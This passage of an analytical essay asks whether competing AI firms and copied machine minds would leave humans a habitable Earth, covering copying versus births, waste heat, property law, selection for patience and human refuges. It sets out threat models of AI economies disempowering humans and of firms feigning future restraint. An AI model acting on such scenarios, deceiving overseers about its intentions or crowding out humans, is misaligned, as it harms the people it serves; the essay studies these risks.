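They also give an example in which people move both ways. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80 per cent of whom stay in the group, while low-fertility women have 0.33, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. Selection makes the high-fertility group three-quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks, by about 1.3 per cent a generation on our calculation. The population would slowly grow if the group kept 82 per cent of its daughters instead of 80.

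Arenberg and colleagues add evidence that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. They studied 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for 60 per cent of the world's births, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but family sizes in both groups fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

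Falling birth rates disprove the claim that inherited fertility guarantees growth. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's scenario, because a group that averages nine children needs to keep only 22 per cent of its daughters. Averages over whole countries, or over sixteenths of India, could easily hide a small sect that meets this condition, and one would be enough. It is unclear whether any group can keep its birth rate and its members for centuries while it grows from thousands to billions. A sect that today buys medicine and machinery from its neighbours might have to become much more like them once it made up a third of the world's population.

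The demographic transition refutes Malthus's claim that richer people will have more children, at least for the past two centuries. Nobody knows whether selection will eventually reverse the transition. *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports that Caplan is confident it will do so fairly soon, but his confidence seems too strong given how birth rates have changed since 2012.

### Births and copies

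The wish for a comfortable life leads people to have fewer children, but it leads companies to make more copies of their software. Parents pay for a child for about twenty years and usually receive little of what it later earns, so a couple can get richer by having fewer children. A company that copies an AI lawyer keeps the copy's earnings and starts receiving them at once, so it gets richer by making more copies as long as the wage exceeds the running cost.

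Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that fertility has fallen because modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage. If so, people had fewer children because their incentives changed, and the decline gives little reason to expect AI firms to hold back when their incentives favour copying.

Copying is also much faster than having children. The sect in the example needs fourteen generations to take world population well past its present level, which is 420 years for humans but only fourteen weeks for software that copies itself once a week. The best argument against Bostrom's forecast for humans is that conditions won't stay the same for 400 years and something new will change people's wishes first, but conditions could quite easily stay the same for fourteen weeks.

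AI copies are also less likely than children to abandon their parent's habits. If an AI makes two copies of itself and 99 per cent of such copies keep the habit of copying, the average number that keep it (p × F) is 1.98. The lineage would shrink only if more than half of its copies dropped the habit. Frequent redesigns could cause that, but an owner who profits from copying would be unlikely to choose a redesign that stopped it.

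Falling birth rates are good evidence about human populations but only indirect evidence about AI populations. They show that culture can override selection, because small families spread around the world within a few generations even though people who had them left fewer descendants. Environmental restraint might spread among AI firms in the same way if firms adopted it faster than careless firms outgrew careful ones. But people who chose small families gained money and free time, whereas restraint costs the firm that practises it and mostly benefits others, so firms have less reason to copy it.

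### What could limit copies

Owners who would rather spend their profits than reinvest them are the closest equivalent to parents who want few children. If a firm earns 20 per cent a year on its capital and the owner spends half the profit, the firm still grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years instead of every four, and it stops growing only if the owner spends all the profit.

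A minority of owners who reinvest all their profits would be like the sect. If they began with 1 per cent and everyone else spent half their profits, they would own more than half of all capital after about 53 years. The heirs of thrifty people are often spenders, much as children leave a strict sect. But an AI firm with a standing order to reinvest does not have to pass its capital to heirs who might spend it. How far competition favours such owners depends on their patience and on what they are saving for.

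Owners' spending might not reduce the number of AI copies much. An owner who spends profits on a private staff of AI doctors, tutors and musicians employs more copies, while one who buys a mountain and leaves it undeveloped employs none. The effect on rivers and farmland would depend on which kind of spending was more common.

Owners could copy a willing AI even if other AI systems disliked being copied, as many people dislike the idea of a large family. In Hanson's example, copies of the one willing lawyer fill the market in the same way.

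Limited human demand could also stop AI copies from multiplying. People want only so many contracts, and once AI lawyers had written them all, another copy would earn nothing from human clients. But AI firms that trade mainly with one another would need more contracts as they grew, and a firm ordered to reinvest everything would not decide it had grown enough, the way parents may decide that two children are enough.

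## Whether an economy of machine minds would leave humans a habitat

An economy that keeps adding copies of AI workers needs physical space for them. Hanson's analysis of where emulations would live is more encouraging for humans than his forecast about wages.

### Hot cities and distant retirees

In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes billions or perhaps trillions of ems living in a few tall cities on Earth. They live close together because a typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed and notices signal delays that a human would miss. Hanson estimates that two such ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. To a typical em, a seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly six centuries (our calculation, as are those below unless we name a source). Hanson therefore expects the whole em era to take place on Earth.

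Computers fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. The pipes bring in icy water and may carry it out close to boiling, while hot air rises into tall clouds. Hanson argues in *City Travel Scaling* that a city like this can grow to any size without overheating, because branching pipes can bring coolant close to every point and carry the heat away.

The cities themselves would need very little land. A hundred circular cities, each 15 kilometres across and about 177 square kilometres in area, would cover roughly 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land. Their mines and power plants could take up far more.

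In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that ems (emulated human minds) would leave the Earth outside their cities to humans "at least for a while". In his forecast, humans live far from those cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments, and their total wealth rises fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. But he thinks this era may last only a year or two before something stranger follows, so humans could lose their habitat within a few years even if his forecast is right.

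### Why machines might respect human land

Hanson relies mainly on property law to protect humans. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs neighbours who respect his property. If the robots settle disputes among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, they can't easily rob humans without weakening the rules that protect their own property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he therefore advises letting ems live, work, lend and trade through the institutions humans use, and warns against imposing heavy special taxes on them or banishing them to space.

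Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar case for AI in general. In their game-theoretic models, today's law leaves humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, though both would be better off at peace. They argue that giving AI systems the rights to own property and make contracts would make them less dangerous to humans.

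A commenter on Hanson's post *Chalmers Reply #2* objected that property is only a social convention. Hanson accepts that everyone else could agree to rob or kill a small group, and that workers could do this to retirees today. Workers rarely do, but today's retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire. Hanson expects old ems to retire to much slower speeds, where they would be about as vulnerable as humans, so ems would have a similar reason to be lenient, though an AI that never retired would not.

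Setting land aside might also reduce output only slightly. If output rises by 0.05 per cent for every 1 per cent more land in use, keeping half of all land out of production would reduce output by about 3.4 per cent. This is a one-time loss, and if every firm bore it equally, none would lose share.

Affection for nature would probably protect it less than one would hope. Hanson expects ems to enjoy visiting nature but to prefer virtual nature, which is cheaper and does less damage. This would spare real forests from a trillion visitors, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to pay for preserving them.

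### Why the land might not stay human

In *Nature is Doomed*, Hanson argues that people have left nature alone only where they couldn't work out how to use it or the resources it used. The main exception in recent centuries comes from high wages. His grandparents farmed poor land in Kentucky during the Depression, and it is now forest because nobody can afford the labour to farm it. If copying machine minds or population growth pushes wages back down, farming such land will become profitable again. He expects competition to reduce nature to farms, pets and small parks within ten thousand years, and more likely within a few centuries.

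He considers a world government that protects nature but thinks one is unlikely because global coordination is very hard. He gave Horgan the same reason for expecting competition to last in *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

People could lose nature and still have a habitat, because they could live beside farms and small parks. Hanson allows that farming will need some working ecosystems until somebody learns to make food without farming. After that, human survival would depend on whether humans could still afford somewhere to live.

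Rising wealth doesn't guarantee that humans could afford land. Suppose that the em economy and land rents double every month, while the wealth of a retiree who owns only company shares doubles every two months because she spends part of her returns. After a year she is 64 times richer, but rents are 4,096 times higher, so she can rent only a sixty-fourth as much land as before. She can buy almost any manufactured good, but she may struggle to pay for a garden.

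A retiree who owns her land pays no rent, but each year she turns down a larger offer from a company that wants to cover her meadow with computers. She also has to pay any tax on land values out of other income, because the meadow earns nothing. Some owners would sell, and those who did would have the most money to spend on more land. A legally protected reserve would avoid this problem while the law lasted, but each year its neighbours would have more to gain from changing the law.

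### The heat that crosses the fence

Property rights could stop firms from building on human land, but they wouldn't keep out the heat from machines. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of extra heat by warming until it radiates more into space. If the economy used 1,200 terawatts from nuclear or other non-solar sources, about six doublings above today's 20, it would add an average of 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat alone would have roughly two-thirds of that effect, even if no firm emitted any carbon dioxide.

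Even very efficient pipes only move this heat out of the cities. Carrying away 1,200 terawatts by heating water from freezing to boiling would take more than twice the flow of all the world's rivers. The cities would have to use the sea or cool the same water repeatedly, and either way the heat would end up in the ocean and atmosphere that humans share.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that humans have added. Six doublings would raise 0.04 to about 2.6, close to the figure in our example. They estimate the resulting warming, ΔT, with this formula:

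ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the surface temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15°C). Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. With Q at 2.4 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of 0.7°C.

Balbi and Lingam regard such results as underestimates, because the formula ignores changes in the atmosphere. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, a common central estimate, 2.4 watts would warm it by about 1.9°C. That would do a lot of harm on top of existing warming, but most of the Earth would stay habitable.

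A few more doublings would change this. Balbi and Lingam collect danger thresholds from earlier research and give a formula for the amount of waste heat that would reach each one.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Energy use, terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 20 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | 22,000 | 10 |
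| 42°C | Risk that the Earth loses much of its water | 172 | 88,000 | 12 |

With the stronger warming estimate, the economy would cause 6°C of warming after seven or eight doublings instead of nine. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) sets its heat limit at an Earth surface temperature of 100°C, which takes 13 or 14 doublings by its formula. That is far too late to be a useful limit for people.

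Selection would have had little time to work by then. The careful firm in the original two-firm example still holds a third of the combined total after ten doublings, but its filters don't reduce waste heat.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast energy use grows. World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1964, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, and at that rate nine doublings take about three centuries. If all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, as AI's electricity use recently has, nine doublings would take about 42 years. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI's electricity use to match all other uses by about 2050, though at their growth rates this would happen closer to 2059.

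In Hanson's scenario, an economy of brain emulations, or ems, doubles roughly every month. If its energy use grew as fast, it would rise about 500-fold in nine months. He expects ems to use much less energy than human brains running at the same speed, but even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would offset only about ten months of growth.

### What it would cost to move the heat elsewhere

Firms could instead use sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Solar panels warm the planet mainly because they are darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfect panel adds only 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power it supplies. A panel that converts 20 per cent of sunlight needs five times the area to supply the same power, so it adds 1.5 watts. The true figure could be much lower over the open ocean, which is already dark. On land, supplying 1,200 terawatts with 20 per cent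 efficient panels would take about 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa. Solar power could reduce the heat problem in some places while making the competition for land much worse.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) discusses moving AI data centres into orbit, where they would have constant sunlight and could radiate their heat away from the Earth. But launches produce heat too, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that a data centre has to run in orbit long enough to offset it. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, and each kilogram in orbit supports 50 watts of computing, the data centre offsets the heat of its launch in about four months, not counting the energy spent on making the fuel and hardware.

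The price could be a bigger obstacle. At 50 watts per kilogram, moving 1,200 terawatts of industry means launching 24 billion tonnes. At $100 per kilogram, this would cost $2,400 trillion, about 20 times the world's current annual output. But an economy 64 times as large as today's would produce that much in less than four months. If the equipment lasts ten years, launching replacements would take about 3 per cent of that economy's output each year at $100 per kilogram, or about 31 per cent at $1,000.

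Even a restraint cost of 3 per cent is significant. If firms normally reinvest 30 per cent of what they produce, losing 3 per cent of output would reduce their growth by a tenth. Firms that moved to orbit would recover some of this loss, because a solar panel there collects about seven times as much sunlight in a year as the same panel on the ground. Firms that built their equipment from lunar or asteroid material would avoid most of the launches.

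If operating in space became cheaper than operating on Earth, firms would leave voluntarily. As long as space cost even slightly more, each firm would prefer to stay while its rivals moved. Governments could remove the advantage of staying by taxing waste heat on Earth, provided they could collect the tax. But an industry that left would trade less with humans, which might weaken the shared institutions that Hanson counts on to protect them.

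### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's reasoning, argue that no policy of this kind could work for long. They imagine machines that mine, manufacture and repair everything they need. Such a system has countless software and hardware parts that constantly affect their surroundings. Some parts happen to have effects that help them last longer or become more numerous, and those parts accumulate whether or not any AI planned it.

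Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions near room temperature. Hardware is mostly inert under those conditions, and making it can require extreme heat and toxic chemicals. Landry and Ellen conclude that the surroundings will drift towards conditions that suit machine parts, until humans can't survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. They argue that the AI couldn't prevent this because it can detect and correct only a small fraction of its own effects, while selection acts on all of them. Error correction would even select for harmful parts that it failed to detect.

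Mitchell Porter objected that this makes extinction plausible but not logically inevitable. He argued that machines have the rest of the solar system to work in, and that intelligent beings can resist incentives, as when parents toilet-train their children or India's Hindu majority refuses, as it long has, to eat cattle. An AI could have a similar instinct against pollution, or a whole society of AI systems could have a culture of protecting the Earth, with several safeguards that would all have to fail at once.

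Ellen replied that a population of machines can't simply decide to leave. Some would go, but those that stayed would have the Earth's resources to themselves, so restraint would have to be almost universal to save humans. He added that self-sufficient machines wouldn't depend on people the way children depend on their parents. He also said that redundant safeguards suit aircraft better than systems that keep changing how they work.

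The point about machines that stay is good because it applies to the firms that refuse to pay for a move into orbit. The argument that control is impossible is much weaker. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking each molecule of air, and keeping the Earth habitable likewise doesn't require tracking every effect of every part. Human survival depends on a fairly short list of things, such as temperature, oxygen and poisons in food. Controlling those for centuries could be extremely difficult, but Landry and Ellen haven't shown that it is impossible.

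Their account of selection also faces the free-rider problem. A machine that altered the whole atmosphere to suit hardware would help its rivals as much as itself, so selection wouldn't favour doing so. Selection could favour changes that mainly benefit the machine that makes them, such as a cold, dry, airtight factory, but humans can live outside that. Carelessness alone could still let waste heat and poisons accumulate as by-products, without any general drift towards conditions that machines prefer.

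### Emulations and other AI

Ems, which are minds copied from human brains, would begin with human memories and values. Many would remember parents, friends and places, and Hanson expects ems in general to be grateful to humans, though not to respect them. He also argues that ems would be too complex for anyone to redesign much, so they would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. They would be more likely to lose some of their interest in certain things, including nature.

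Ellen doubts that software emulations of human minds ("ems") would reproduce human emotions, which depend partly on hormones and other chemistry throughout the body. He and Landry expect an em economy to eventually stop trading with humans and make the Earth unfit for human life, as they expect any other self-sufficient machinery to do.

Even if ems (emulated human minds) began as perfect copies of people, they might not protect human land for long, since employers would copy the ems that worked best, and a love of nature would add little to their output in office work. Ems also wouldn't need to breathe, so an em who loved her human grandchildren would want clean air for their sake rather than her own, as any other AI would.

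An AI that isn't an em (a copy of a human brain) gets its initial goals from training. Training might leave it with no concern for humans, or with a stronger and more reliable concern than most people have. Developers could train it to value a cool planet and not to want wealth, whereas an em would inherit human ambition along with human kindness.

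## Whether competition favours patient agents, and what they would protect

An AI that values a cool planet can do little to protect it if thriftier rivals come to own nearly everything. Thrift usually comes from patience, meaning a low discount rate, which gives later gains nearly as much weight as present ones. If competition selects for patience, that might seem to help the Earth, since people often blame pollution on companies that plan only for the next quarter.

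### Why savers end up owning more

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and their capital earns 20 per cent a year. One spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows at 19 per cent, while the other spends 3 per cent and grows at 17. With continuous growth, the first is a hundred times as rich as the second after about 230 years, and it would take just as long if capital earned 5 per cent or 50. In a common textbook model, an owner spends a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate, so these two would have discount rates of 1 and 3 per cent. The numbers here and in later examples are our own unless we name a source.

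Patience can also make up for the cost of restraint. If filters cut a careful owner's return from 20 to 18 per cent and it spends 1 per cent, it grows at 17 per cent, while a careless owner that spends 4 per cent grows at 16. Careful owners could therefore increase their share of wealth for a while if they were also more patient. But an owner that is both patient and careless grows at 19 per cent and eventually outgrows both.

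Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which preferences natural selection leaves in a population that has grown to its limit. In their model, everyone ends up with the preferences that are fittest given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. The survivors act as if they cared about later generations exactly as much as their own. They follow the golden rule of saving, which gives every generation the highest consumption that can last.

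To see how the golden rule works, suppose yearly output equals the square root of capital, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year. If people always save a fifth of output, they end up consuming 1.6 units a year. If they save half, they end up consuming 2.5. If they save four-fifths, they end up consuming only 1.6, because most of their output goes to replacing worn-out capital. Selection in Hansson and Stuart's model would favour saving half.

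The environment in that model sustains the agents themselves. If the agents were AI copies, the same result would mean a planet holding as many machines as possible, with nothing to ensure that land was set aside for people.

### Patience in a growing population

Selection can favour a discount rate above zero. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the rate in Hansson and Stuart's model equals the long-run growth rate of the population. Hansson and Stuart estimate it at zero to a few per cent a year, based on European population growth since 1500. Collins adds that people in Western countries save much less than the golden rule recommends, so the model probably leaves out something important, such as risk.

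Sexual reproduction adds some impatience. In 1994 Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a mother who gives up something now so that her daughter can have more a generation later. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so selection favours the sacrifice only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. In general, the discount rate that selection favours is

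(−ln r)/T + n

Here r is the relatedness between giver and receiver, T is the delay in years, and n is the population's growth rate. If r is one half, a generation is 28.9 years and the population does not grow, the rate is 2.4 per cent a year, which Rogers considers reasonably close to real long-term interest rates.

His full model, which also accounts for people's ages and chances of survival, predicts that young adults discount the future fastest. A woman of 20 should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about 53 per cent of its face value, but people of every age should discount benefits more than 50 years away at roughly 2 per cent a year. The model leaves out culture, though Rogers thinks this may reduce its accuracy only a little.

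An exact copy has a relatedness of 1 to its original, so the first term in the formula disappears. This is why Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, expected very patient minds in a future where sexual reproduction is no longer the main way of passing on information. But the growth term remains. For a lineage of AI firms that grows by 20 per cent a year, a unit of wealth a hundred years from now is worth about one 83-millionth of a unit today. This is true even if the lineage is patient, because one unit reinvested today would grow to about 83 million units by then.

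The same principle explains Hanson's finding in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that colonists in a steadily moving wave will wait any length of time for an investment's returns, provided those returns keep up with the wave. A forest restored at an abandoned oasis yields its returns behind the wave, so it is not a good investment for them, however patient they are.

### Which investors survive

According to Hanson's summary, a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that selection among investors favours maximal patience, the most accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner.

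Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a related result for economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, for example by buying insurance. In such an economy, only discount factors and beliefs determine which consumers survive in the long run. A discount factor is the present value of one unit that arrives a period later, so a patient consumer has a discount factor close to 1.

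Patience can compensate for bad predictions. Suppose two owners with logarithmic utility bet every year on whether the price of copper will rise. One correctly puts the chance at 70 per cent and the other at 50. If they save equally, the mistaken owner falls behind by about 8 per cent a year, like the even dividers in Lo and Zhao's model. But if the mistaken owner saves 99 per cent of its wealth each year and its rival saves only 90, the mistaken owner eventually holds nearly all the wealth. A very patient owner could presumably also afford other expenses, including filters, as long as no equally patient rival did without them.

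The theorem depends on complete markets. Blume and Easley show that when some markets are missing, patience and accurate beliefs may no longer determine who survives, and differences in what owners want from their wealth can also matter. The argument about restraint assumes that a very important market is missing, since nobody can charge a firm for the air it pollutes, so the theorem does not directly cover that economy. A later paper by Blume and Easley adds that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

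Blume and Easley's work on firms is less encouraging for restraint. In a model where a firm's scale depends on its retained earnings, they find support, under reasonable conditions, for the claim that only profit-maximising firms survive. A firm that buys pollution filters when nobody will pay it to do so isn't maximising profit, however far ahead it plans.

### Who inherits an automated economy

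Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that when the rich accumulate more capital, interest rates fall and wages rise, because extra equipment is of little use without more workers to operate it. So far, this has partly offset the gains from saving. Once robots can do all the work, they argue, extra capital will stay useful and the heaviest savers will keep pulling further ahead.

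Trammell and Patel expect such a world to go to the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to the plan. This contradicts the forecast that strict religious sects will come to dominate the world through high birth rates, though they think the sects might still win if governments capped inequality.

The right amount of risk here is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. If an investor can repeatedly make a bet with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of their wealth each time, which yields average growth of about 2 per cent a round. An investor who stakes half loses about 3 per cent a round, and one who stakes everything soon has nothing. Selection would therefore favour owners that insure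 carefully against their own ruin. They would pay to prevent storms or floods that threatened their factories, but human extinction would not ruin an owner that no longer did business with people.

Trammell and Patel expect more owners to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and they note that AI agents may be able to bind themselves to a policy more easily than people can. Binding commitments could also protect environmental restraint, since an owner could require a trust to keep its filters running forever. But competition would favour trusts without that requirement.

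A commenter on the essay argues that AI systems will probably eventually own the capital themselves, because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do. If so, selection for patience would act on the AI systems. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes the separate claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

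The technology analyst Ben Thompson raises the most relevant objection. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law stays stable. Saving is worthwhile only if the saver still owns the savings later. If owners face a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything to a thief or a hostile government, even a perfectly patient owner should discount the future by about 5 per cent a year. Insecure property would therefore weaken selection for patience, though it would hardly favour restraint.

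One of Trammell and Patel's proposals might unintentionally help environmental restraint. They suggest that governments could require every owner to spend a minimum fraction of its wealth each year, to stop the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else. If filters and nature reserves counted as spending, a careful owner could meet the requirement by buying them, without falling behind a careless owner that spent the same amount on yachts. Trammell and Patel warn that some owners would try to pass off investments as spending, and any that succeeded would outgrow both.

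### When a patient owner destroys a living resource

Even an owner that wants to stay rich forever may destroy a renewable resource. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed why in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, which deals with animals such as whales. The paper considers a sole owner, so nobody else can take the animals first and the free-rider problem does not arise. The owner can leave the animals to breed, or sell them and invest the money. If the population grows more slowly than the invested money would, and the last animals are still worth more than the cost of catching them, the owner makes the most money by selling them all.

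Suppose a company owns a lake that holds 100,000 tonnes of fish when nobody is fishing. The stock grows by 4 per cent a year when the fish are scarce, and more slowly as the lake fills. Each tonne sells for $1,000 after costs, however many the company catches. Selling one more tonne pays if the interest on $1,000 is greater than the value of the extra fish that the tonne would have added each year. The best stock to keep is therefore

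50,000 × (1 − i/4) tonnes

where i is the interest rate in per cent. At 4 per cent or more, the best stock is zero.

| Interest rate | Fish left in the lake (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37,500 | 938 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 750 |
| 3% | 12,500 | 438 |
| 4% or more | 0 | 0 |

The lake can sustain a yield of at most $1 million a year, and that requires keeping a stock of 50,000 tonnes. If the company instead sold those 50,000 tonnes, it could earn $5 million a year on the proceeds at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

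The company could plan for the next ten thousand years and still empty the lake, because it can sell the fish and buy machines that multiply faster. So selection for patience does not protect a slow-growing resource while the economy around it grows quickly. But a steadily rising price could protect it. If fish became 6 per cent more valuable every year, a stock that grew by 4 per cent a year would be as good an investment as machines that earn 10 per cent.

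Later economists found that Clark's result depends on his assumptions. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser dropped the assumption that each tonne is worth the same however many the owner sells. Extinction can then still be the most profitable choice when interest rates are high, but only if the stock starts small. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) criticised a related model and showed that even a very slow-growing species should survive under a different assumption about how harvesting works.

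These objections apply better to fish than to land. The last few fish in a lake are expensive to catch because they are hard to find, but a bulldozer can clear the last meadow as cheaply as the first. AI firms also wouldn't flood a market by clearing land if they used all of it themselves.

A low discount rate doesn't always save a species. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper considered animals that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. If the initial stock is small enough, the owner does best to kill what remains, whatever the discount rate. A patient owner that would look after a healthy forest might therefore clear one that was badly damaged when inherited.

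A patient owner would take better care of slow-growing resources once the machine economy had stopped growing, because other investments would then pay very little. That could easily be too late to keep the Earth habitable, since waste heat could make large areas too hot for people about three doublings of energy use before firms used as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### What patience cannot protect

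No firm owns the atmosphere as the company owns its lake. Suppose a project to clean the air costs $1 million once and saves industry as a whole $100,000 a year forever. An owner of all industry would earn 10 per cent a year on the project. An owner of 1 per cent of industry would receive $1,000 a year, a return of 0.1 per cent, and would fund the whole project only if no other investment returned more. An extremely patient owner in a stagnant economy might therefore pay for some cleaner air, provided that the machines benefited from it.

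If environmental restraint benefits only humans, a selfish owner gains nothing from it, however far ahead the owner plans. A far-sighted firm would look after its bearings, its coolant and the soil under its foundations, but could let the topsoil wash away.

### Competing now and caring later

A firm that cares about people might still compete as ruthlessly as its rivals, grow as fast as they do, and spend its fortune on people after the competition is over. If restraint slowed a firm's growth by 10 per cent, its share of the economy would fall from half to about a twentieth over 44 doublings. If it put off restraint until after those doublings, it would keep its half and have about ten times as much to spend.

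The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means money, power or other resources that their holders can later use for any purpose. The name comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes copy, or "steal", the other's winning strategy.

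Firms can serve many values well by delaying spending on them. A firm that wants to fill distant planets with happy people can wait, much as Shulman's "Eudaimonians" could copy the "Locusts" until the end of their race. Selection for patience would even help, since an impatient firm would be tempted to spend too soon. A firm that wants to restore a damaged wetland could invest $1 million at 20 per cent a year instead of spending it now, and have $237 million after 30 years. If recreating the wetland then costs $50 million, waiting is clearly better.

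That calculation fails if nobody can recreate what was lost. Neither $237 million nor $237 trillion would let a firm bring back people who had starved in the meantime, or a species that had left no living cells or usable genetic record. The firm would also have contributed to the loss, because it polluted as much as its careless rivals while it waited. Humans could die out before they received any help, even if the economy was by then full of firms that had always intended to help them.

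Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, pointed out that delay may matter, in which case equal influence over the long-run future might not get people what they really want. Christiano had allowed that people who care less than others about the long term would have less influence over it, but he thought this might give badly aligned AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's value. People need to breathe this year, which puts them in an especially weak position to match a rival that can wait a million years.

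### Waiting until the last safe moment

A caring firm could wait for a shorter time and change course just before the damage became irreversible. Suppose that caring and careless firms each have half of an economy that has already doubled eight times, and that a ninth doubling would produce a disastrous amount of waste heat. If the caring firms stop growing now, the careless ones need about 1.6 doublings to bring the economy to that size. If the caring firms shut down, the careless ones need two. At 20 per cent growth a year, stopping growth would delay the disaster by about two years, and shutting down would delay it by about four.

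To save the Earth, the caring firms would have to stop their rivals as well, for example by buying them out or paying them to move into orbit. Waiting would give them more money for this, but not much more. If they had restrained themselves from the beginning and grown 10 per cent more slowly as a result, they would still hold about 36 per cent of the economy by the time the careless firms had doubled in size eight times, compared with 50 per cent if they had waited. Firms that wait also need to know where the danger begins, and damage that builds up slowly may pass a point of no return decades before anyone notices.

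Outsiders would find it hard to tell a firm that planned to change course from one that didn't, because both would behave identically until the last moment. A careless firm could promise restoration without giving anything up. Even a sincere firm might lose its good intentions in one of the upgrades it needed to keep up with competitors.

### Seeds, genomes and refuges

A firm could make more of the damage reversible by saving a small part of what it expects to destroy. Seeds are the easiest to save. Seed banks already store many crops at low temperatures, and a firm could store many more for almost nothing. But the seeds of some plants, such as oaks and cocoa, die when dried and frozen, and storing a plant's seeds doesn't save the insects and fungi it needs.

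Genomes take up even less room, since a human genome fits on a memory stick. To make a person from one, a firm would need to build a living cell with the right DNA, grow a baby from it, and find someone to bring up the child. Nobody can yet build such a human cell from a digital file alone. If future machines could do all of this, they might bring back the species, but the first generation would be orphans, and the process would not bring back the people who had died.

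A refuge for living people would preserve much more. If a sealed habitat with food grown under lamps uses 20 kilowatts per person, a refuge for 10,000 people would need 200 megawatts, about one part in six million of the energy in a 1,200-terawatt economy. A firm with 1 per cent of that economy could supply the refuge with one part in 60,000 of its own energy. It would lose almost no share even over 44 doublings, so selection would be very unlikely to eliminate the practice.

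Moving all 8 billion people into refuges would take about 160 terawatts, or 13 per cent of that economy's energy. Deferral with a small refuge is therefore a reasonable plan for a firm that cares only that humans exist in the distant future. A firm that cares about people now alive would have to commit far more resources while it was still competing.

Some of the damage outside would eventually repair itself. If firms moved their machines off the planet, the waste heat would stop at once and the oceans would slowly cool, so descendants of the people in the refuge might live outdoors again after some centuries. But the refuge would have to last that long. If it had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Several refuges would be much safer, unless they all depended on the same AI or the same supplier of spare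 parts.

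## When human rewards can keep restraint alive

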